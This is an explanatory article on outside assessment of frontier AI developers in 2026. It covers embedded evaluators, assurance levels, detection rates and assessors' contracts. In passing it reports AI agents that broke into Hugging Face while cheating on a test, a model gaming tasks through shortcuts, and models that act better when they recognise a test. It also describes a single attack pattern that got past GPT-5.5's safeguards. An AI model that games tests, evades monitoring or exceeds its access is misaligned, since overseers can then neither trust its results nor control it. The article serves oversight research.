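# Third-party assessment of AI developers by assessors with no authority over them

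## What an assessor without authority is, and who acts as one in 2026

Third-party assessment of an AI developer is the examination of the company's AI systems or safety practices by an outside person or body, the assessor, who then reports a conclusion. Writers in the field also call the assessor an evaluator or an auditor. Outside inspection has long been routine for company accounts, consumer products and food, but it is new at the companies that build the most capable AI models. In 2026, assessors examine these companies by invitation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published at the end of September, reported that no law yet required a developer to have an outside assessor.

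An assessment is supposed to give someone other than the developer assurance, meaning justified confidence, that a stated safety claim is true. The claim has to be precise enough for evidence to show it false, which rules out statements like "We take safety seriously." "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is precise enough, and is one of four claims that the assessor Apollo Research has agreed to examine at OpenAI.

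### Why a developer's own word is not enough

A developer knows far more about its systems than the people who rely on its statements, and it benefits when they believe it. If a company would call a model safe whether or not it was, the statement should not change a reader's confidence in the model's safety. The risk of lawsuits and lost customers gives real companies some reason not to lie, but the reader cannot tell how strongly that risk restrains them. A company can also mislead without lying, for example by running ten tests and describing only the seven that went well.

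Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders usually cannot tell from public material the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. They reject publishing everything as a remedy because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

A case from November 2026 illustrates the confidentiality argument. The nonprofit METR had studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's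 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The safety reason is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic, and nobody outside can check how much of the redacted material it covers.

So someone has to examine the system in private and report the conclusions publicly. The reader must now trust this assessor, which may miss a fault through ignorance, or find it and keep quiet out of self-interest. Either way, the reader gets a false pass, a favourable conclusion about a system that has the fault. An assessor's detection rate is the probability that it finds a given kind of fault when that fault is present.

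### What is left without governance authority

Governance authority is the power to compel access, order changes, block a release or impose a penalty. Public agencies and courts hold some or all of these powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law and can demand documents, has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's October article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, partly over a July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR investigated the same incident but cannot demand documents or sue.

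An assessor with none of these powers can examine what the developer gives it access to and report what it saw, as far as its contract allows. It can also decline to give a favourable opinion or withdraw from the assessment.

An assessor with the right to examine a model may still get little time to do so. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before public release. It got four, and cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, gives 20 business days as the minimum often necessary. A regulator with power over the release could have delayed it until the tests were done.

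Public reports by an assessor without authority influence a developer through the people who read them. A house surveyor has no power over the seller either, but the survey matters to the seller because the buyer can walk away. For AI developers, the equivalents of the buyer are the users, investors, insurers and policymakers whom Brundage and colleagues expect to rely on audits. If none of them would act differently after a bad report, the developer has little reason to fear one.

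Declining or leaving an assessment gives an assessor limited leverage. An outsider who hears nothing from an assessor cannot tell whether it refused to approve the system, ran out of time or was never invited. Silence is evidence only if people already knew the assessment was under way, and they learn much more from an exit if the assessor is allowed to explain it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that mandate evaluations and set their extent.

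The evidence from 2026 suggests he is mostly right about who sets the terms. But a developer that has publicly promised to admit assessors suffers some harm when one of them quits and says why. The harm is small if another assessor will take the job on the same terms. That is a good reason to adopt the standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues want, which are meant to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

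### Neighbouring roles

Inspectors in older industries sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines itself, as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In a second-party assessment, a customer or business partner examines the developer to protect its own interests. A third party is supposed to have no stake in the result.

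Some assessors don't fit neatly into the category of third party. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025 and published the results in late August, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes. A rival has the skill to do the testing and no loyalty to the company under test, but it could profit from a harsh report, or from an understanding that each side goes easy on the other. The results are weak evidence against both suspicions, because Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as an outside assessor in September 2026, is also Anthropic's business partner, since the two companies already run a joint business group.

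Evaluation, audit and review differ in what the assessor examines. In an evaluation, the assessor typically gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, verifies a developer's safety and security claims and measures its systems and practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. A review starts from something the developer has already written. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which does not bind Anthropic, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

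People in the field use these words loosely, and a reader can easily read too much into a favourable result. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. A good evaluation result may therefore cover one model under one set of conditions without showing how the company monitors that model once its staff start using it.

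State-licensed verifiers, which scarcely exist yet, would sit between private assessors and regulators. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed them in June 2025 as Independent Verification Organizations. The government would license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria (CNBC, 2026), so a developer would no longer be the only judge of who is fit to assess it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight assessors could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains the idea, and California has enacted a version. A licence certifies the verifier but does not give it governance authority. Whether a failed verification has any legal effect depends on what else the statute provides.

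The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are harder to classify. Both are public bodies, but they depend on developers' consent for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* refers to voluntary agreements with "research and standards bodies". In its filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI listed the two institutes, under their earlier names, alongside METR and Apollo as third-party assessors. Under such agreements they have no governance authority. But their governments can legislate, so a developer that refused one of them would take a risk that it would not take by refusing a nonprofit. The institutes may also know things that private assessors do not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where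 developers may lack the data or the expertise.

### Who the assessors are

Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. These are the ones that matter most for the events of 2026:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley with fewer than 50 full-time staff, measures what AI agents can do on their own and investigates incidents.
- Apollo Research, which started in May 2023 and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. Its assessments in 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark.
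- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation and builds open tools for doing so.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, evaluates models' biological capabilities.
- Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits should run; Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is there.
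- Accenture is the one large commercial firm on the list. Faculty, its specialist AI business, leads the work at Anthropic.

In November, Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, also agreed to work with OpenAI. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Most of the work will help the developer, and it provides assurance only to the extent that outsiders can see it.

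### From tests before release to assessors inside the company

Voluntary testing of this kind goes back to 2023, when OpenAI began to support outside evaluations of early checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) with the launch of GPT-4. By GPT-5, in 2025, the outside tests covered long-running autonomous work, scheming, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers usually granted non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

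The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in that approach. Internal agents caused the incident while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in wider access, but its point about timing holds regardless, because a test at release cannot stop what a model does inside the company before then. OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident afterwards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

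On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. An embedded assessor works inside the developer for a period, with access to internal systems, records and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge the same day, promising "employee-like access". Within days Anthropic had named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 September, urged developers to begin at once, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also proposed that assessors should have the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar risk work.

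On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a one-page document in which each company undertakes, among other steps, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess its safety practices. Safety practices include more than a model's test scores, so this commitment goes beyond the usual tests before release. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves the kind of assessor open, and CNBC found no answer yet to who would fund these third parties, what access they would get or whom they would report to. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it.

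In October OpenAI was still finalising its contracts. It had also fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, an assessor who cannot compel testimony depends on people who are willing to talk, and Balesni reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties.

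METR's work at Anthropic ended on 29 October after eleven weeks, and its report followed on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This was high-access work, but McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had pledged and said it began well before the pledge.

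OpenAI's agreements with assessors became public in mid-November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, of 13 November, describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce, Apollo, METR and Goodfire and linked the programme to OpenAI's commitments under the Accord. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) promises a team of six for four months. The arrangement with METR was less settled, because OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct two assessments and had agreed to one of them only preliminarily.

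This clearly does not honour Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published on 28 November, judged the four assessors credible but the pledge unmet, and hoped that the pilot would lead to the fuller version. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

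## Choosing the claim to assess and working out what a pass would show

When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes this point about the company's own claims, and it applies equally to an outside assessor's. Before negotiating access or payment, an assessor has to decide what to examine and which claim the result should support, because readers can easily mistake a good result on one question for a good result on another.

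### Five things an assessor can examine

A capability assessment tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a long hacking operation without help. The assessor has to get the model to do its best, a process called elicitation. If the assessor does this badly, the model fails at tasks it could do and looks safer than it is. The model's performance depends a lot on the harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps.

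OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget, so even the better score was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Scores can also come out too high. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

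If the claim is that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the assessor should worry most about underestimating what the model can do. It needs tasks close to the feared harm, along with a harness and budget that a capable attacker could obtain. It also has to read the transcripts as well as the scores, and it should work out the cost of a success. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay about $2,500 per success, which may be a low price for the harm in question.

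A reassuring capability result does not show how the model will use the abilities it has. Anthropic treats the model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm as a separate matter, and OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for it. The result also may not carry over to other settings. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that an agent that shows a capability in the laboratory may meet limits in a particular use.

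Safeguards are the filters, monitors and blocking systems around a model. A claim about a safeguard is precise only if it specifies the kind of attacker, since almost any filter will stop someone with little skill or persistence. According to OpenAI, the UK institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests in the test set. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from one turn to the next. A tester who only wrote prompts by hand might have given the same safeguards a pass.

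The assessor therefore needs the exact configuration that users will face and a budget that matches the attacker's. Even then, a pass doesn't show that the system can withstand attacks nobody on the team thought of. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many more adversaries are looking for them.

A developer's own risk report takes less work to assess, because the developer has assembled the argument. The assessor needs the evidence behind the report, including results the developer left out, and has to trace how each conclusion follows from that evidence. The Forum's list of common flaws includes selective use of data, circular arguments and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But documents describe how a company intends its protections to work, so finding the argument sound does not establish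 that a monitor described in the report was in fact running.

Compliance with a published safety framework is a narrower question. A framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explore having an external party check whether the company follows its framework. They break the design of a review into six questions:

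- Who could conduct it?
- What information could the reviewer consider?
- How could the reviewer assess compliance?
- What could the parties disclose outside the company?
- How could the findings guide development and deployment?
- When could the review take place?

For each question they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could begin with a modest review and still be ambitious about, say, disclosure. They expect reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also see drawbacks, including security risks and damage to the company's reputation, which they think practices from other industries can partly reduce.

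The reviewer has to turn each commitment into something checkable. If a framework requires a hacking test before staff use a new model, the reviewer needs the date of the test and the date of first use. A vaguer commitment, such as a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, is harder to check because the reviewer must either supply a standard or accept the company's. Even full compliance doesn't show that the framework is good, since a company can comply by promising a weak test and running it.

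The largest thing an assessor can examine is the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work at this level to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole from one component. They say risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and note that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company might have an excellent monitor that covers only half of its internal deployments.

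To assess an organisation, the assessor needs security records, records of decisions, interviews with staff and evidence of how the company uses its computers, as well as access to the models. A team of ordinary size cannot examine all of that closely, so it has to sample, and the quality of its conclusion depends on the quality of the sample. Measurement also gets harder as the scope widens. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result.

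### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments by their purpose. One purpose is confirmation, in which the assessor checks work the developer has already done. The assessor can rerun the developer's tests, for which it needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Reruns sometimes reveal mistakes in the original code, or show that a small change in a prompt changes the result. The assessor can also review the method without running anything, although this will not catch bugs. It might consider, for example, whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes.

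In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses its own methods, such as new tasks or new attacks. Two different methods that give the same result are better evidence than one method used twice, because they are less likely to miss the same problems. The Forum warns that outside methods vary in quality and that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field like biosecurity.

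In supplementation, the outsider lends the developer expertise or staff, for example by designing a biology test for internal use. This may well make the model safer, but it gives the public little assurance because the outsider is not examining a claim on behalf of anyone other than the developer. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, is close to supplementation.

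The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model that is far from any dangerous threshold, and that assessors usually rerun only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This saves effort, but it relies on the developer's own tests to establish how far away the model is. If the developer elicited the model badly, the model will seem far below the threshold and receive the least scrutiny. An assessor with limited time should rerun at least one of the results that seem far below a threshold, using a stronger harness.

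### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors can examine the same object but differ greatly in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade this with AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should meet at least AAL-1, and that the leading ones should aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

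At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor would make still fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, it could rule out that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered. This is much more demanding than finding no sign of deception, because the auditor would need good reason to think that a company determined to hide, say, a second training run would have failed.

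Auditors get more access at higher levels, which can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Higher-level audits also take longer because the auditor accepts fewer statements without checking them. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are hard to place on the scale because the access looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1, but the work covers one family of risks rather than the whole company.

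Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing its models and the software around them. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly.

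### Claims that evidence can contradict

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's own safety claims. The assessor would try to verify or falsify each claim, then publish the result. This resembles a financial audit, in which the company prepares the accounts and the auditor gives an opinion on them. Apollo limits the proposal to scheming and any resulting loss of control, and calls it a minimal starting point.

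A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. One is that no model ever attempted subversion during internal deployment. Versions of the four claims became the subject of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI.

To assess this claim, somebody first has to define an attempt, including whether it counts if an agent works around a broken permission to finish its task. The assessor then has to establish which deployments the company's logs cover, and for what period, before searching them. A single confirmed attempt shows that the claim is false, but a search that finds none cannot prove it true. How strongly such a search supports the claim depends on how likely the assessor was to find an attempt if there had been one.

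Claims about training need different evidence. In arguing for "training-run assessments", Apollo lists intermediate versions of the model, records of training episodes, reward signals, datasets and the developer's response to warning signs.

Small changes of wording can make a claim much easier to meet. Apollo's October list includes the claim that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. In OpenAI's version for the pilot, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the claim is that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". This version covers only the test results, so a model could meet it and still have the propensity.

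Fixing the claims in advance protects the reader, because the assessor cannot quietly swap a hard question for an easy one and the developer cannot say later that it meant something else. But the developer may offer only claims it already knows to be true. OpenAI wants assessors to work on clearly defined questions that both sides have agreed on, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge.

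These positions are compatible if the assessor starts from agreed claims, may follow a lead beyond them, and lists what it did not examine. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, offers a template for the list. The template covers the auditor's identity, scope, methods, access, process integrity and review arrangements, and requires a statement of assumptions and limitations. With this information, readers can at least notice if an important claim was not assessed.

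### Harms that a narrow scope leaves out

A claim can be precise and still concern the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in September 2026. The paper warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. An audit under such a law can be accurate without helping job applicants.

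The plans for frontier AI have a similar gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors. They are safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a given setting; critical safeguards; capabilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and AI self-improvement; and serious incidents of misalignment. Brundage and colleagues also list four areas, but theirs include social phenomena such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, which have no obvious place on OpenAI's list. A safeguard against encouraging self-harm might count as critical, but only if OpenAI and an assessor decide that it does.

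There is a decent argument for OpenAI's choice to put catastrophic risks first. There are few assessors, and a catastrophe would be worse than everyday harms and harder to reverse. Everyday harms also leave traces outside the company that journalists, doctors and courts can find, whereas outsiders have little chance of spotting a dangerous capability before someone uses it. But much of the evidence of everyday harms is in private conversations that only the company holds. The choice is defensible as long as nobody presents the result as a finding that the product is safe.

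The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that the relevant risks will come to light only through impartial inquiry with no limits on its scope. Any single assessor has to stop somewhere, but several with different specialities can cover more. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations across the priority areas of risk and to let them report where their conclusions differ.

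### What a pass is worth

The UK AI Security Institute has described an independent evaluation as a snapshot and considers the science too new for evaluators to certify that a system is safe. A pass can still be informative, and simple arithmetic shows how informative.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious fault at 10% before the assessment. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would have the fault. Assume the assessor never raises a false alarm, so all 900 sound systems pass. If it detects 80% of the faulty systems, the other 20 also pass, and they make up about 2.2% of the 920 passes. If it detects only 30%, 70 faulty systems pass. They make up about 7.2% of the 970 passes, so a pass lowers the reader's estimate only slightly from 10%.

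This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With a prior chance p of a fault and a detection rate d, the chance that a system has the fault even though it passed is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The table gives the result for other starting points.

| Detection rate | Prior chance 1% | Prior chance 10% | Prior chance 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
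| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

A worrying system that passes a good assessment can still be riskier than an ordinary system that passes a poor one. A reader who put the risk at 30% beforehand would put it at 7.9% after the system passed an assessment with an 80% detection rate. That is higher than the 7.2% that the weak assessment left for a reader who started at 10%. So two people can accept the same report in full and still disagree about whether to use the system.

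If the assessor also wrongly fails 20% of the sound systems, 720 of them pass alongside the 20 faulty ones, and the chance that a passing system has the fault rises from 2.2% to 2.7%. These false alarms weaken a failing result more than a passing one. The assessor now fails 260 systems, of which only 80 have the fault, so a developer could fairly object that most failures are mistakes.

A second assessor helps if its errors are independent of the first one's, which is the reason for using different methods. If two such assessors each catch 80% of faulty systems, only 4 of the 100 faulty systems pass both, and the risk after two passes is about 0.4%. If the second assessor misses exactly the faults the first missed, the risk stays at 2.2%.

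Extra assessors can also make a published pass less reliable. Suppose a developer privately hires three independent assessors, each with a detection rate of 80%, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. A faulty system has a 49% chance of passing at least one of the three assessments. Even if the published report is honest and competent, a reader who doesn't know about the other two assessments would calculate a remaining risk of 2.2%, when it is about 5.1%.

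### Measuring the detection rate

An assessor cannot work out its detection rate from its past results, because nobody knows how many faults it missed. It can measure the rate with seeded faults, which someone else plants in the material without telling the assessor where. If the task is to search logs for agents that tried to disable their monitors, a separate team could insert logs of staged attempts and count how many the assessor finds.

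Say that the team plants 300 faults and the assessor finds every one. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, since a lucky run is possible. Call the miss rate m. If the faults are independent, the chance of finding all 300 is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. The larger m is, the less likely a perfect score becomes, and the usual convention is to rule out any value of m that would have produced the perfect score less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

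(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is about −m, so 300m is about 3 and m is about 1%. The same steps give a bound of 3/n for any reasonably large number n of seeded faults, which is why statisticians call this bound the rule of three.

The miss rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, which will give a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular assessor misses fewer than 1% of faults, which would depend on prior beliefs about the assessor. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

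Seeding three hundred faults is practical when each fault is a short log, but much less so when each is a hidden goal in a model, because every fault may require a separately trained model. If an assessor finds 10 out of 10 seeded faults, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. For a claim about a whole organisation, it is hard to see how anyone could plant enough realistic faults to measure a miss rate.

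The rule also applies to the model's behaviour. If a model behaves well in 300 independent test runs, the rate of bad behaviour is below about 1% per run, with the same confidence. If the company then runs the model a million times, a rate just under that bound would mean nearly 10,000 incidents, so a few hundred clean runs are weak evidence about rare but serious behaviour.

### How real tests break the assumptions

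The 300 faults have to be representative of real ones, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. People plant the faults they can imagine, and assessors look for much the same ones. An assessor might find every crude attempt to switch off a monitor but miss almost every slow attempt spread over a hundred harmless-looking steps. A single detection rate is an average over some mixture of faults, so the reader needs to know which mixture.

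Independence often fails too. A team that needs 300 faults in a hurry may write ten and vary the details. If the assessor tends to find all the variants of a fault or none, the test has about ten independent results, and the bound goes back up from 1% to 26%.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. If so, even a very large number of clean runs shows little about how it behaves outside the test.

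Capability tests have further problems, several of which OpenAI lists in its playbook. A model may refuse a dangerous task, and a careless scorer will record that as inability. Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the scoring is wrong, which also makes the model look weak. A model whose training data included the answers will look stronger than it is. OpenAI recommends that assessors check samples for these problems in every assessment and report how many results were affected. A second party can check the first by repeating part of the work, but it will reproduce the error if it uses the same faulty task.

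Developers and assessors mostly describe their detection rates in words rather than numbers. A post from Redwood Research examines how Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous. That conclusion depends on the company's tests being likely to find such tendencies, and Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that they were. METR relied on a similar judgement in its first Frontier Risk Report, but was less confident in it. The Redwood post's author thinks current assessments of this kind are less reliable than the developers say.

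The disagreement matters to anyone relying on a pass. If a reader put the risk at 10% before the assessment, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 30% more than triples the risk that remains after a pass. Words like "moderately confident" fit either rate. An assessor who cannot measure the rate could still give a range for each kind of fault and explain where it came from, so readers could put their own prior into the formula.

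## Writing the contract that governs reporting and independence

An assessor without authority needs a contract that gives it the right to see records, publish conclusions and come back next year, and the company it is about to examine has to be willing to sign it. A regulator can rely on a statute for those rights. Without the right to publish, an assessor may choose a precise claim to test, find that it is false and be unable to tell anyone.

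### Why a contract is a poor substitute for a statute

The parties to a contract cannot foresee every dispute. Suppose they sign a contract in November that names the model under assessment, and in January the developer starts training its successor. It may then be unclear whether the assessor can see the successor's logs. A rule about successors could settle that, but the developer might then merge two models or change what it calls a training run.

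Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover every situation that might arise. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning an asset matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The developer owns the models, the logs and the building, so every gap favours the developer unless the two sides have agreed on a different default.

Even a clear clause may be hard to enforce. A lawsuit would probably outlast a four-month project. The assessor might also struggle to prove a financial loss, since a missing log mostly harms people who aren't parties to the contract.

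A lot therefore depends on promises that no court will enforce. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed such promises in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). A formal contract has to use terms that a judge can verify. A relational contract is an informal understanding, and it can depend on things that only the two parties observe, such as whether a log was really relevant. It lasts only while both of them do better by keeping it. In a simplified version of their condition, a party keeps its promise if

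G ≤ (V − A) / r.

G is the one-off gain from breaking the promise, V is the yearly value of the relationship to that party, A is the yearly value of its alternative, and r is its yearly discount rate. Dividing a yearly value by r converts it into the total discounted value of all future years.

Suppose that working with a respected assessor is worth an extra $2 million a year to a developer, mostly in credibility. If the discount rate r is 10%, the future relationship is worth $20 million. The assessor then writes a report that the developer would pay $15 million to suppress. Suppressing it would end the relationship and cost the developer $20 million, so the developer allows the report to be published.

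If the chance of another contract was only 30% anyway, the future relationship is worth $6 million to the developer, and suppression is profitable. It is also profitable if another assessor would step in and bring nearly as much credibility, because losing the first assessor might then cost the developer only $500,000 a year, or $5 million in total.

Relying on goodwill is a particular problem in pilots, because the developer decides what to redact after the assessor has finished, when the two may have little future work together to protect. Promises about the report therefore belong in the formal contract, in words a judge could apply, while the parties can leave more of the daily access to goodwill.

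The assessor also wants the next contract and may soften a conclusion to get it. And the developer loses nothing by breaking a promise if the people whose trust it wants never hear about it.

### Terms from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's terms are the easiest to study because the company and its assessors have described them several times. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains the earliest description, with excerpts from contracts with outside testers. Testers could use their results for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI had approved the text in writing. The contracts treated both the testers' results and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and catch factual errors.

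Some work was still published under these terms. OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on o1 among the work that came out after a review. Similar conditions applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In an opening note on independence, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A reader can't tell what METR would have written if it hadn't needed approval.

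In September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which sets five minimum conditions for embedded assessment:

1. The assessor is independent and has full editorial control. The developer doesn't own or govern it, has no other significant business with it and never makes payment depend on its findings.
2. The developer admits several assessors with different expertise and lets them report where their conclusions differ.
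3. The assessor can publish its methods, findings, access and terms, subject to a short and limited redaction process, and can speak to the board without a filter.
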